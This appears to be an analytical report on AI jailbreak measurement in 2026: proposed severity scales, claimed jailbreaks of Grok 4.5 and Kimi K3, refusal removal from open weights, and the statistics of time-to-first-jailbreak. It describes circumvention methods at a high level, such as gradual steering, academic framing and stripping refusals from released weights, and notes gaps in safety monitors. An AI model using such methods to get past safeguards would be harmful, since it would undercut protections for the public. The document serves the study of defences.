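Anthropic also blamed the episode on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Without one, developers can't agree on which findings are most urgent, and governments have no standard for when to act. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

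The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores places a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise if, for instance, the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or nobody can fix the weakness soon.

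The next table applies these rules to the Amazon finding and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak, a single prompt that unlocks all of Mythos 5's hacking ability. The last column assumes a trusted tester found the same prompt after months of work and told only the developer.

| Criterion | Amazon finding | Universal jailbreak posted on X | Same jailbreak, kept confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models did the same | 4: speeds up even experts | 4 |
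| Breadth | Low: several flaws, one kind of task | Highest | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: several manual steps | Highest: works at the first try | Highest |
| Discoverability | 0 at first, then high | Highest | 0 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 | Lower total, which reviewers may raise |

Only the first row, capability gain, matters for the Amazon finding. The finding's discoverability rose after Anthropic and Moussouris described the method in public, but that did not change the result. If officials had instead decided that the technique offered slightly more than other models did, the capability gain would have been 1 and the other rows would have counted. The scale would therefore have narrowed the dispute in June to a question that an experiment can answer, though it would not have settled who should run the experiment.

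Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points roughly multiplies the risk. If each point tripled the danger, two more points would make it nine times as great. A zero for discoverability then multiplies the risk by a small number rather than by zero, which is reasonable because someone else may later find the same technique. A zero for capability gain is different, because an attacker who gains nothing from a jailbreak is no more dangerous for having it.

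The capability score also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible as a measure of uplift, but it means that if one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models get lower severity scores even though the world has become more dangerous.

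0DIN, which sells jailbreak testing, scores each technique from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The share of tested developers affected counts for 25% of the score and the share of tested models for 15%. The other 60% depends on how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on every model tested therefore gets 4 points regardless of what it produces. The formula has no separate term for uplift over existing tools, so it could give the Amazon finding a score above zero. 0DIN's scale suits a company comparing techniques across the industry, while Anthropic's is closer to what a government needs when deciding whether to act on one model.

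Neither scale specifies who does the scoring. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so an outsider who finds one may have nowhere to submit it for scoring. A published rubric at least lets outsiders see which score they disagree with. But the decisive zero in the Amazon case came from Anthropic's own tests.

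By November the idea had moved beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The proposal did not yet mean that the Forum's members had adopted the system.

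Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would operate without government oversight. In June, Anthropic said that common rules should be part of "strong regulation". A body run by the developers would have them judge the severity of jailbreaks in their own products.

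## Grok 4.5, Kimi K3 and later releases of 2026

SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned. Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days later. Pliny claimed to have jailbroken both models, and on 24 July announced a technique that supposedly worked on every flagship model but would stay private.

### Grok 4.5

Within hours of Grok 4.5's release, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken it, according to *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails*, an article by the security vendor Penligent. The screenshots appeared to show answers about making illegal drugs, explosive materials and malicious software, and about extracting toxins. Pliny described presenting the requests as academic or security work and gradually steering the conversation towards the forbidden content.

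Gradual steering had worked well on earlier Grok models, so it would have been more surprising if Grok 4.5 had resisted everything Pliny tried.

Pliny also claimed "zero refusal", which is harder to assess without the number of attempts. A model that refuses one request in three would still answer five in a row about 13% of the time. Penligent also pointed out that the screenshots did not show which version of the model Pliny had used, through which product, or whether the answers were technically correct. Penligent sells security products and had a commercial reason to make the jailbreak sound worse, so its caution is fairly credible.

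It is unclear which safeguards Pliny faced. SpaceXAI's safety framework describes refusal training, system prompts, and filters on requests and answers. The coding company Cursor, which helped train the model and offers it in its products, said it had added safeguards because of the model's hacking ability. The two companies' products may use different filters, so a jailbreak that works in one may fail in the other. Pliny either got some material past filters for drugs or toxins or, if no such filters were active, had to overcome only the model's own refusals.

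SpaceXAI had published no full analysis of the claim by 11 July, three days after the launch. Its safety page had documents on earlier Grok models but no model card for Grok 4.5. The lack of a model card made the claim harder to judge than Pliny's claim about Fable 5, which outsiders could compare with a system card that described what professional testers had achieved.

Nobody is known to have confirmed the claim independently. On 14 July, six days after the launch, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had got sexual and violent images out of Grok with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them. That finding concerned image generation, which can have separate safeguards, so it does not show whether Grok 4.5 would explain how to extract a toxin.

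### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among AI developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Pliny claimed to have jailbroken this model too. Without a timestamped copy of the post, it is not possible to say reliably how long after the release Pliny posted or what the examples covered. No reply from Moonshot or independent replication has turned up.

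Pliny said that Kimi K3 lacked the classifiers used on American models. If so, it relied mostly on refusal training to prevent misuse, as GPT-4o did in 2024, and no other safeguard would stop a prompt that got past the refusals. Moonshot knew how to block requests with a filter outside the model, as its service had done with Kimi K2.6. But that filter was probably meant for political content, so it would not have stopped requests for attack code.

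A government test supports the remark where hacking is concerned. On 23 July, a week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. The American models in the comparison were tested without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have. The testers did not check Pliny's examples or report on safeguards for chemistry or biology.

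A jailbreak of Kimi K3 may therefore have been unnecessary for hacking. If the model would have written the same exploit without the jailbreak prompt, the prompt's capability gain would be zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale. The jailbreak would then rank as CJS-0, however dangerous the model was.

How dangerous Kimi K3 was depends on its capabilities, and the test results were mixed. On a test of 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

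The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

These averages probably understate the gap to the American models, because later steps need longer sequences of actions, as TechInformed noted. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if directed to and given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

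A hacker who couldn't get past an American developer's safeguards could therefore use Kimi K3 instead. This supports Pliny's argument that attackers who meet a strong safeguard will switch models. The argument has a limit, though, because an attacker who switched to Kimi K3 got a much less capable model.

### What releasing the weights changes

Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 11 days after the launch. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that they were available by 30 July. Until the weights were released, everyone used the model through a service that Moonshot controlled, so it could have blocked Pliny's prompt, added a classifier or banned accounts.

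Afterwards, anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run the model without those controls and remove its trained refusals, as Perplexity had done with R1's refusals on political topics.

Only one person has to do this work, because anyone who downloads a successfully altered copy needs neither Pliny's prompt nor any skill at jailbreaking. Someone has already posted an altered copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, presenting it as a model for alignment research and red-teaming. The alteration may not have worked on every subject, and it may have weakened the model's abilities.

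Moonshot can't recall the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, stresses that this limit applies to all such releases. Moonshot attached a custom licence, but a licence restrains only people who are willing to follow it or afraid of being sued.

The first jailbreak of the hosted service therefore matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Pliny's prompt gave access to something that Moonshot was going to give away within two weeks. It still had some value to people who can't run the model themselves and have to rely on a hosted copy, whether from Moonshot or another provider. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times more than a good laptop has.

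A more useful question is what such a model can do without its refusals. Four days before the planned release of the weights, UK AISI and CAISI partly answered this question for hacking. Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released in October. Leaving out that material limits what a user can get by removing the model's refusals.

### The technique Pliny withheld

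On 24 July, Pliny announced a universal technique that worked on all flagship models, but declined to publish it, partly for fear of further model bans.

That fear was understandable, because the US government had forced Fable 5 off the market six weeks earlier and a published jailbreak for every leading model might have given officials a reason to act again. Pliny objects to refusals because they restrict what people can do with a model, and a ban would restrict people far more.

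The decision was a big change from 2024, when Pliny posted the complete GPT-4o prompt. If publishing a jailbreak can make everyone lose access to a model, a poster who cares about access has a reason to post only weaker techniques. If others reason the same way, public posts will increasingly understate what skilled attackers can do.

A less flattering motive may also have played a part, since an announcement without a technique brings attention and nobody can show that it is false. Withholding the method also avoided a repeat of the dispute with Anthropic over the Fable 5 screenshots.

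The claim is partly plausible. Given AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks, each flagship model probably had one. Techniques can also carry over between developers' models, as the Mindgard prompt did from ChatGPT to Grok. But it is a stronger claim that a single technique works on all of them. The UK government noted in its summary of AISI's earlier work that protection still varied between companies, and a method that beats refusal training on Kimi K3 could easily fail against the classifiers on Fable 5. FAR.AI's test, published five days after Pliny's announcement, found a wide gap in protection between Fable 5 and two competitors' models.

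Given Pliny's record, the technique was quite likely universal by Pliny's own loose standard. A technique that met AISI's stricter standard on every flagship model would have been one of the most important jailbreaks anyone had found, and the announcement alone is poor evidence that this one did.

No later publication, independent confirmation or announced disclosure to developers has turned up. Pliny may have told the developers privately, and such reports often leave no public trace. Anthropic's HackerOne programme was open by then, but most developers had no equivalent, which makes a technique that affects every developer harder to report.

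Reporting a jailbreak does not guarantee a response either. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, reports a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic does not answer emails about a jailbreak that still works. In July the researcher and colleagues from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots. This is the researcher's account, and nothing links it to Pliny's technique. If the account is accurate, Anthropic had months to fix a weakness it had been told about.

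Pliny could have supported the claim without publishing anything by letting AISI test the technique on several models. AISI could then have announced which subjects the technique unlocked on which models, as AISI did for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### GPT-5.6 and the launches that followed

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, the day after Grok 4.5. A search found no launch-day jailbreak claim by Pliny. This is very weak evidence that the model was robust, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch.

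Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* summarises those results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and apparently did not make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and added mitigations before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

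Unlike people posting on X, AISI could read the monitoring system's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. The few hours AISI needed therefore don't indicate how long a member of the public would take. But the weaknesses existed, and someone without this access might still find them more slowly.

OpenAI's automated search also found a universal jailbreak, after using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. OpenAI tested the strongest jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark whose tasks can involve using software tools hundreds of times. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, completed 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability.

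With blocking on, the same jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added mitigations aimed at it. Penligent warned against reading the 83% as the share of attacks that would succeed on the public service. The 0% result also calls for caution, because it covers only one known attack on one version of the system.

The table lists the launches from July to December 2026. "None found" means only that no public jailbreak claim made within a few days of the release turned up.

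| Model | Release | First public claim | Interval | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | Pliny | Within hours | None found |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July, after a limited preview from 26 June | None found | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Pliny | Not established | None found |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected organisations first | None found | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | None found | – | – |
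| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | None found | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By mid-November | None found | – | – |
| Gemini 4 | By early December | None found | – | – |

The empty rows are weak evidence. The searches for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were limited to Pliny, so they could have missed a security company's report or a post by someone less well known. Short posts on X are also hard to find months later unless a publication covered them. Failed attempts rarely become public, so a model with no posts may have resisted many attackers, or few people may have attacked it.

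Staged releases also make the interval harder to define. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview 13 days before the general release. Astra, which OpenAI considers much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, went to selected organisations on the first day and to ChatGPT's paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Suppose a subscriber got access on 6 September and posted a jailbreak that afternoon. The model would have lasted three days from the announcement, but only a few hours from when that subscriber could first try it.

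## What the time to the first jailbreak measures

When an outsider jailbreaks a model on the day it launches, the developer seems to have done a poor job. The outsider found a weakness with only a few hours and a chat window, although the developer had months, paid experts and full access to the system. The developer either missed the weakness or knew about it and released the model without a fix. SC Media's coverage of GPT-5 invited this conclusion by reporting that several groups had jailbroken the model "despite recent changes to its safety training".

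The person who finds the first public jailbreak is the fastest of everyone who tried, so a short time to the first jailbreak doesn't show that any one person was likely to succeed. Similarly, a big lottery often has a winner within a week even though each ticket has a tiny chance of winning.

### The fastest of 200 people

Suppose *N* people start attacking a new model at the same moment, and each finds jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour. One person working alone would need 1/*r* hours on average to find the first. If the attackers work independently, their rates add to *Nr*, so the average wait for the first jailbreak is 1/(*Nr*) hours. Doubling the number of attackers halves the wait, as does making the model half as hard to jailbreak.

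If 200 people, half a percent of the membership of Pliny's Discord group in late 2025, all tried to jailbreak a model at once, a model that takes one person 10 minutes would last an average of 3 seconds. A model that takes one person 7 hours would last about 2 minutes. The second model is 42 times as hard to jailbreak, but nobody could tell from the news, because cropping a screenshot and writing a post takes longer than 2 minutes.

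The table gives the average wait for other numbers of attackers and levels of difficulty.

| Average effort for one person | 20 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 7 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 333 hours | 17 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 7,000 hours | 15 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

These are averages, and any single wait depends heavily on luck. Even if we knew exactly how many people were trying, one wait would give a very rough estimate of the difficulty, with a 95% confidence interval from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times it.

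Comparing two launches is no more informative. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak and attract equally many attackers, the chance that one lasts at least *k* times as long as the other is 2/(1 + *k*). Grok 4 "fell" in two days and GPT-5 in one, and luck alone would produce a ratio of at least two about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o lasted about four hours and Fable 5 about 25.5 hours, a ratio of 6.4. Luck alone would produce a ratio at least that large about 27% of the time.

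### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak rule out

A developer can use the same model to estimate the minimum effort a jailbreak takes from a bounty that nobody wins. In one such bounty, Anthropic counted more than 1,000 hours of work without a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding nothing in *H* hours is e^(−*rH*), which falls to 5% when *rH* is about 3. So 1,000 hours without success imply, at 95% confidence, that a universal jailbreak takes at least about 333 hours on average.

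If 200 people each spend 24 hours trying, they put in 4,800 hours in total. At an average of 333 hours per jailbreak, they would find about 14, and the first would take an hour and 40 minutes on average. A developer can therefore report in good faith that its bounty is unbeaten and face a real universal jailbreak hours later. The average effort may also be far above 333 hours, since the bounty only sets a minimum.

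A model would have an even chance of lasting one day against 200 people if jailbreaking it took an average of about 6,900 hours of work. To establish at 95% confidence that the average is at least that high, testers would have to work for about 20,700 hours without finding a jailbreak. That is more than twice the 9,000 hours of outside testing that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. Automated attackers can make up some of the shortfall, but there is no obvious way to convert hours on a chip into hours of human work.

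### Where the model goes wrong

A constant rate treats jailbreaking as a matter of luck, which reasonably describes someone who resends a request until it works. Developing a new technique involves steps that have to come in order, so 200 people can't finish a seven-hour project in 2 minutes. If the project has seven steps that each take an hour on average, the first of 200 people would typically finish after about two hours. The first of them would still find the 10-minute jailbreak in seconds if it needs only luck. An attentive reader could notice that difference, so launch-day speed can reveal some hardening when attackers have to invent a technique.

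The rate also changes during the day. Attackers try their old templates first, which either work quickly or not at all, and progress may then slow until someone shares an attempt that nearly worked. Developers can also lower the rate for particular users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can apply a more cautious refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. A persistent attacker may therefore face a harder target later in the day.

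Attackers also differ widely in skill. Suppose 199 of the 200 people are each 100 times slower than one expert. Together they equal about two more experts, and the seven-hour model would last an average of 2.3 hours instead of 2 minutes. So *N* should be the number of experts or their equivalent, which nobody knows for any launch. It presumably grows with a model's fame. A developer whose launches attract ten times as many skilled attackers has to make its models ten times as hard to jailbreak for them to last as long before the first jailbreak.

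Attackers also don't work independently. If 200 people paste in the same prompt from X, they are closer to one attacker who tries 200 times. Many attackers learned from the same posts, so they share blind spots. The first jailbreak therefore takes longer than the formula predicts, although sharing a promising idea can speed it up.

The most serious problem is that the formula assumes every attacker wants the kind of answer the developer worked hardest to block. A person posting on X can choose any forbidden subject, including ones that the UK institute found much easier than biology. Suppose attackers divide their time evenly among ten subjects that each take 10 minutes, and the developer then makes one subject 42 times harder. The average wait rises from 3 seconds to 3.3. Safeguards on the most dangerous subject could therefore improve greatly without visibly changing the time to the first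 jailbreak.

The target may even be a different model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was true of some of Pliny's Fable 5 examples. If Anthropic is right, the 25 and a half hours before that post partly measure how long it took to get answers from another model.

The time to the first jailbreak covers only the first success, which can also be far from a usable attack. OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work on a single hacking task, because serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each turn, the effort required rises rapidly. For example, if an attacker got past the safeguards on 90% of turns and had to start again after every block, each attempt would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing 100 turns.

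Most of these corrections, apart from the choice of target, make the predicted waits longer. This fits the claims described earlier, which came hours or days after release, not seconds, though some of that time must have gone into getting access, noticing a success and writing it up. Even with the corrections, a quick jailbreak doesn't prove poor hardening. We would need to know how many people tried, how skilled they were, what they wanted and what they shared to infer from the wait how hard a model is to jailbreak, and a launch-day post contains almost none of that.

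### Hours of expert work

The amount of work a jailbreak takes is more informative than how soon the first one appears. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts only the time an expert spends working on the attack. The expert has to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This largely deals with the problems of crowd size, skill and target.

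The 40-fold rise mentioned earlier comes from two such tests on requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first model took 10 minutes because a publicly known technique worked. Jailbreaking the second, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, and the tester had to develop a new technique. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop one like the second.

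There were only two tests, and luck affects an expert's search too. If finding a jailbreak were purely a matter of luck, the times for two equally hard models would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. The result is therefore fairly good evidence by itself that the models differed in difficulty, and it is stronger because a known technique was no longer enough on the second model.

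Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said the institute was working on better ones. One difficulty is that attackers also improve, and Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. Testers presumably knew more in 2025 than they had six months earlier, so the 40-fold rise may understate how much harder the second model was to jailbreak.

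The time experts need to jailbreak a model also differs between developers, which headlines don't show. Davies said his team might need 30 minutes for the latest models from some companies and five hours for others. The institute attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. In a public attack competition run with Gray Swan, scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, which gives little support to the idea that smarter models resist manipulation better without extra work.

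The institute's later results on hacking are less encouraging. Its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours, and it could not check OpenAI's fixes because the copy it received had a configuration problem, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside testers, but OpenAI already knew about those jailbreaks.

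Nobody outside OpenAI had established how long the same experts would have needed on the public version. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, guessed that someone equally skilled would need only "modestly more than six hours". Whether that is right depends on how many other weaknesses there were. Suppose GPT-5.5 had ten equally easy-to-find weaknesses, and an expert needed six hours on average to find any one of them. Fixing one would raise the average to 6 hours and 40 minutes, and fixing five would raise it to 12 hours. The fix would have left experts nothing to find only if GPT-5.5 had a single weakness.

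The tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that there were many weaknesses. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, even after OpenAI had fixed earlier ones. If few weaknesses had remained, the later rounds should have taken much longer or failed. The system card doesn't give times for the individual rounds, so we can't tell whether jailbreaks were getting harder to find.

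Part of the explanation may be that the hacking safeguards were weaker than the biology ones. OpenAI reported that, in tests built from difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk hacking cases. An attacker can more easily find a way to disguise a request when the monitor misses about one case in five.

The time experts take to jailbreak a model is a good way to compare models only if the subject, the access and the standard for success stay the same. The figures "over 7 hours", "six hours" and "within hours" don't meet that condition, so they don't show that safeguards stopped improving. The first is for biology and the other two are for hacking, which is harder to block because it has many more legitimate uses. The testers of GPT-5.6 also had far more access than the public.

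### Counting what still works

Another approach is to run the same set of attacks against each new model. 0DIN found that 130 of the jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. That looks like rapid progress, and 0DIN had little reason to exaggerate it, since it sells a scanner for finding jailbreaks.

The number for Fable 5 is the least certain. 0DIN writes that it ran its test before Anthropic suspended the model, but also that the suspension cut the testing short. If Fable 5 had been as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, 0DIN would have found 11 working jailbreaks after testing about 12% of its catalogue. 0DIN does not say how much of the catalogue it tested, how large the catalogue is, or whether the catalogue grew between tests. The drop from 130 to 91, about 30%, was not affected by a shortened test.

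Some of the improvement may also be limited to known techniques, since a model can resist everything in a catalogue and still be easy to jailbreak with something new. 0DIN runs a bug bounty that pays researchers for jailbreaks they disclose responsibly, so Anthropic may have known about some of the techniques and trained against them. Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin probably helped too.

Even so, the counts show differences between the models that launch-day timing misses. 0DIN could truthfully have announced a jailbreak of each model soon after its release. If the catalogue contained 500 entries and a tester tried them in random order, the first success would come after about 4 attempts on Opus 4.7, 5 on Opus 4.8 and 42 on Fable 5. At one attempt a minute, jailbreaking Fable 5, the most resistant of the three, would take about 42 minutes.

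OpenAI's tests of refusal training allow a similar comparison. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives refusal rates for the cybersecurity prompts described earlier, which were built to beat older models. By those rates, the attack success rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Astra might also have learned to recognise the style of particular attackers. To check this, OpenAI used an attacker model that played no part in Astra's training to write half of the prompts. Astra also improved against attackers that could adjust their approach over several messages, which were also unlike those used in training. These tests give better evidence of general resistance than a test on familiar prompts, although OpenAI chose the attackers and the grading.

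Astra's refusals are harder to get past than Sol's, but with its classifiers off, a crowd would still get past them quickly. An attacker drawing from these prompts would need 2.4 attempts on average to get past Sol's refusals and 12 to get past Astra's. If 200 people made one independent attempt each, the chance that Astra would refuse them all is about 1 in 50 million. A single success against Astra's refusals would therefore be weak evidence about whether OpenAI had improved them. This calculation does not predict how long Astra would last on launch day, because the public version also has classifiers.

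Such results are clearer when reported as the chance of at least one success within a stated number of attempts. A reader who expects a more persistent attacker then at least knows to adjust the number of attempts. Gray Swan used this measure for prompt injections hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page. It estimated that, with 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed at least once in 27.0% of scenarios with Sol and 8.5% with Astra. Astra's jailbreak result was also 8.5%, but this is a coincidence.

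The time to the first jailbreak also doesn't measure how hardening affects ordinary users. A model that refused every request would never be jailbroken, but it would be useless. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the safeguarded version of Astra on both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These were not jailbreak attempts, but a jailbreak test also needs to include harmless requests, because otherwise a developer can improve its score just by blocking more of everything.

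### What launch timing can still show

A quick jailbreak shows that a safeguard is weak or absent when nearly anyone who tries can succeed, because the number of people trying then hardly affects how long the first success takes. The UK institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The number of people who succeed is better evidence of a weak safeguard than the time of the first success. GODMODE GPT was informative partly because reporters with no particular skill could use it.

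For harder jailbreaks, posters could help by reporting how many attempts they made and how long they worked. Albert and Polyakov both gave rough working times for GPT-4. These times are more informative than the time since launch because they measure one person's effort and do not depend on how many others were trying.

The strongest evidence of poor hardening in a launch-day post is an old technique that still works. How quickly someone posts it hardly matters, because a jailbreak that had been public for a year reflects just as badly on the developer if someone first tries it in the second week. FAR.AI's finding that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the next is therefore stronger evidence of poor hardening than even a very short time to the first jailbreak.

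A developer is partly excused for not fixing an old technique if the fix would block too much legitimate work, as it might with requests to repair code. It also matters whether the technique worked unchanged or needed substantial changes. Spending six hours adapting a template is closer to finding a new one. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to Fable 5's safeguards, so its success was not a failure to fix an old problem.

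The time to the first jailbreak could also show differences between developers if their models got equal attention. There was nearly such a test in July 2026, when Pliny claimed a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 but apparently not of GPT-5.6, which was released a day later. GPT-5.6 may well have been harder to jailbreak, but Pliny could also have been busy with Grok, or have tried GPT-5.6 without posting the result.

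One pair of launches would rarely show which model is harder to jailbreak. If attackers gave both models equal attention, one would have to last 39 times as long as the other for luck to be an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Even the tenfold gap in expert time that Davies described between companies would not be enough. With ten launches from each developer, an average difference of about 2.5 times would meet the same standard, but few developers release ten flagship models before their safeguards and their attackers have changed completely.

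Long waits for a first jailbreak could be more informative than short ones. If 200 people each attacked a model for 24 hours and all failed, we could be 95% confident that a jailbreak would take them at least 1,600 person-hours on average. But nobody counts failed attempts, so a launch day without a jailbreak may reflect 4,800 person-hours of attempts or hardly any.

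## What the posts show and what developers try to prevent

Most people who were first to jailbreak a new model have chosen to show something vivid and easy to recognise, such as swearing, a drug recipe or a Molotov cocktail. Developers build their strongest safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber attacks that could do far more damage.

### The harms behind the strongest safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also focus on the worst outcomes. Each company describes the capabilities a model would need to have before it required the strongest protection.

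| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Helps a novice "create known biological or chemical threats" | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
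| Anthropic | Significantly helps people "with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | See below |
| Google | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause harm on the same scale |

Google's first threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's clearest statement on hacking is the list of uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes attack software, sabotage and exploit development.

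These thresholds describe what a model can do over a whole project, so one accurate paragraph about a poison doesn't show that a model has crossed them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the top level for hacking. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI wants its safeguards to stop people from using Astra for that kind of work against critical systems, which is much more serious than writing a phishing email.

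### The content people post

The table sorts the content from the cases described earlier. The examples from Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 come from Pliny's screenshots, which nobody has independently confirmed.

| Content | Models | Relation to the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Insults, swearing and sexual material | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Grok's image generator | None |
| System prompts | Bing Chat, Fable 5 | None |
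| Drug recipes | GPT-4o, Grok 4, Grok 4.5 | Harmful, but not a weapon |
| Incendiaries and explosives | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4, Fable 5, Grok 4.5 | Can kill, but usually on a much smaller scale |
| Hacking help and simple malware | GPT-4, Fable 5, Grok 4.5 | Right subject, but no evidence of the necessary skill |
| Toxins | Grok 4, Grok 4.5 | Closest to the biological and chemical thresholds |

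A modest example can be most informative when it involves hacking, because Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block all malware development, including debugging, however simple the malware is. A genuine screenshot of Fable 5 writing a basic virus would show that a classifier had failed, even if any beginner could find similar code online. But Anthropic allows questions about historical flaws and the analysis of existing malware, and it leaves scams and cryptocurrency theft outside these classifiers. A post that says only that Fable 5 answered a hacking question could therefore describe something Anthropic permits or something it prohibits outright.

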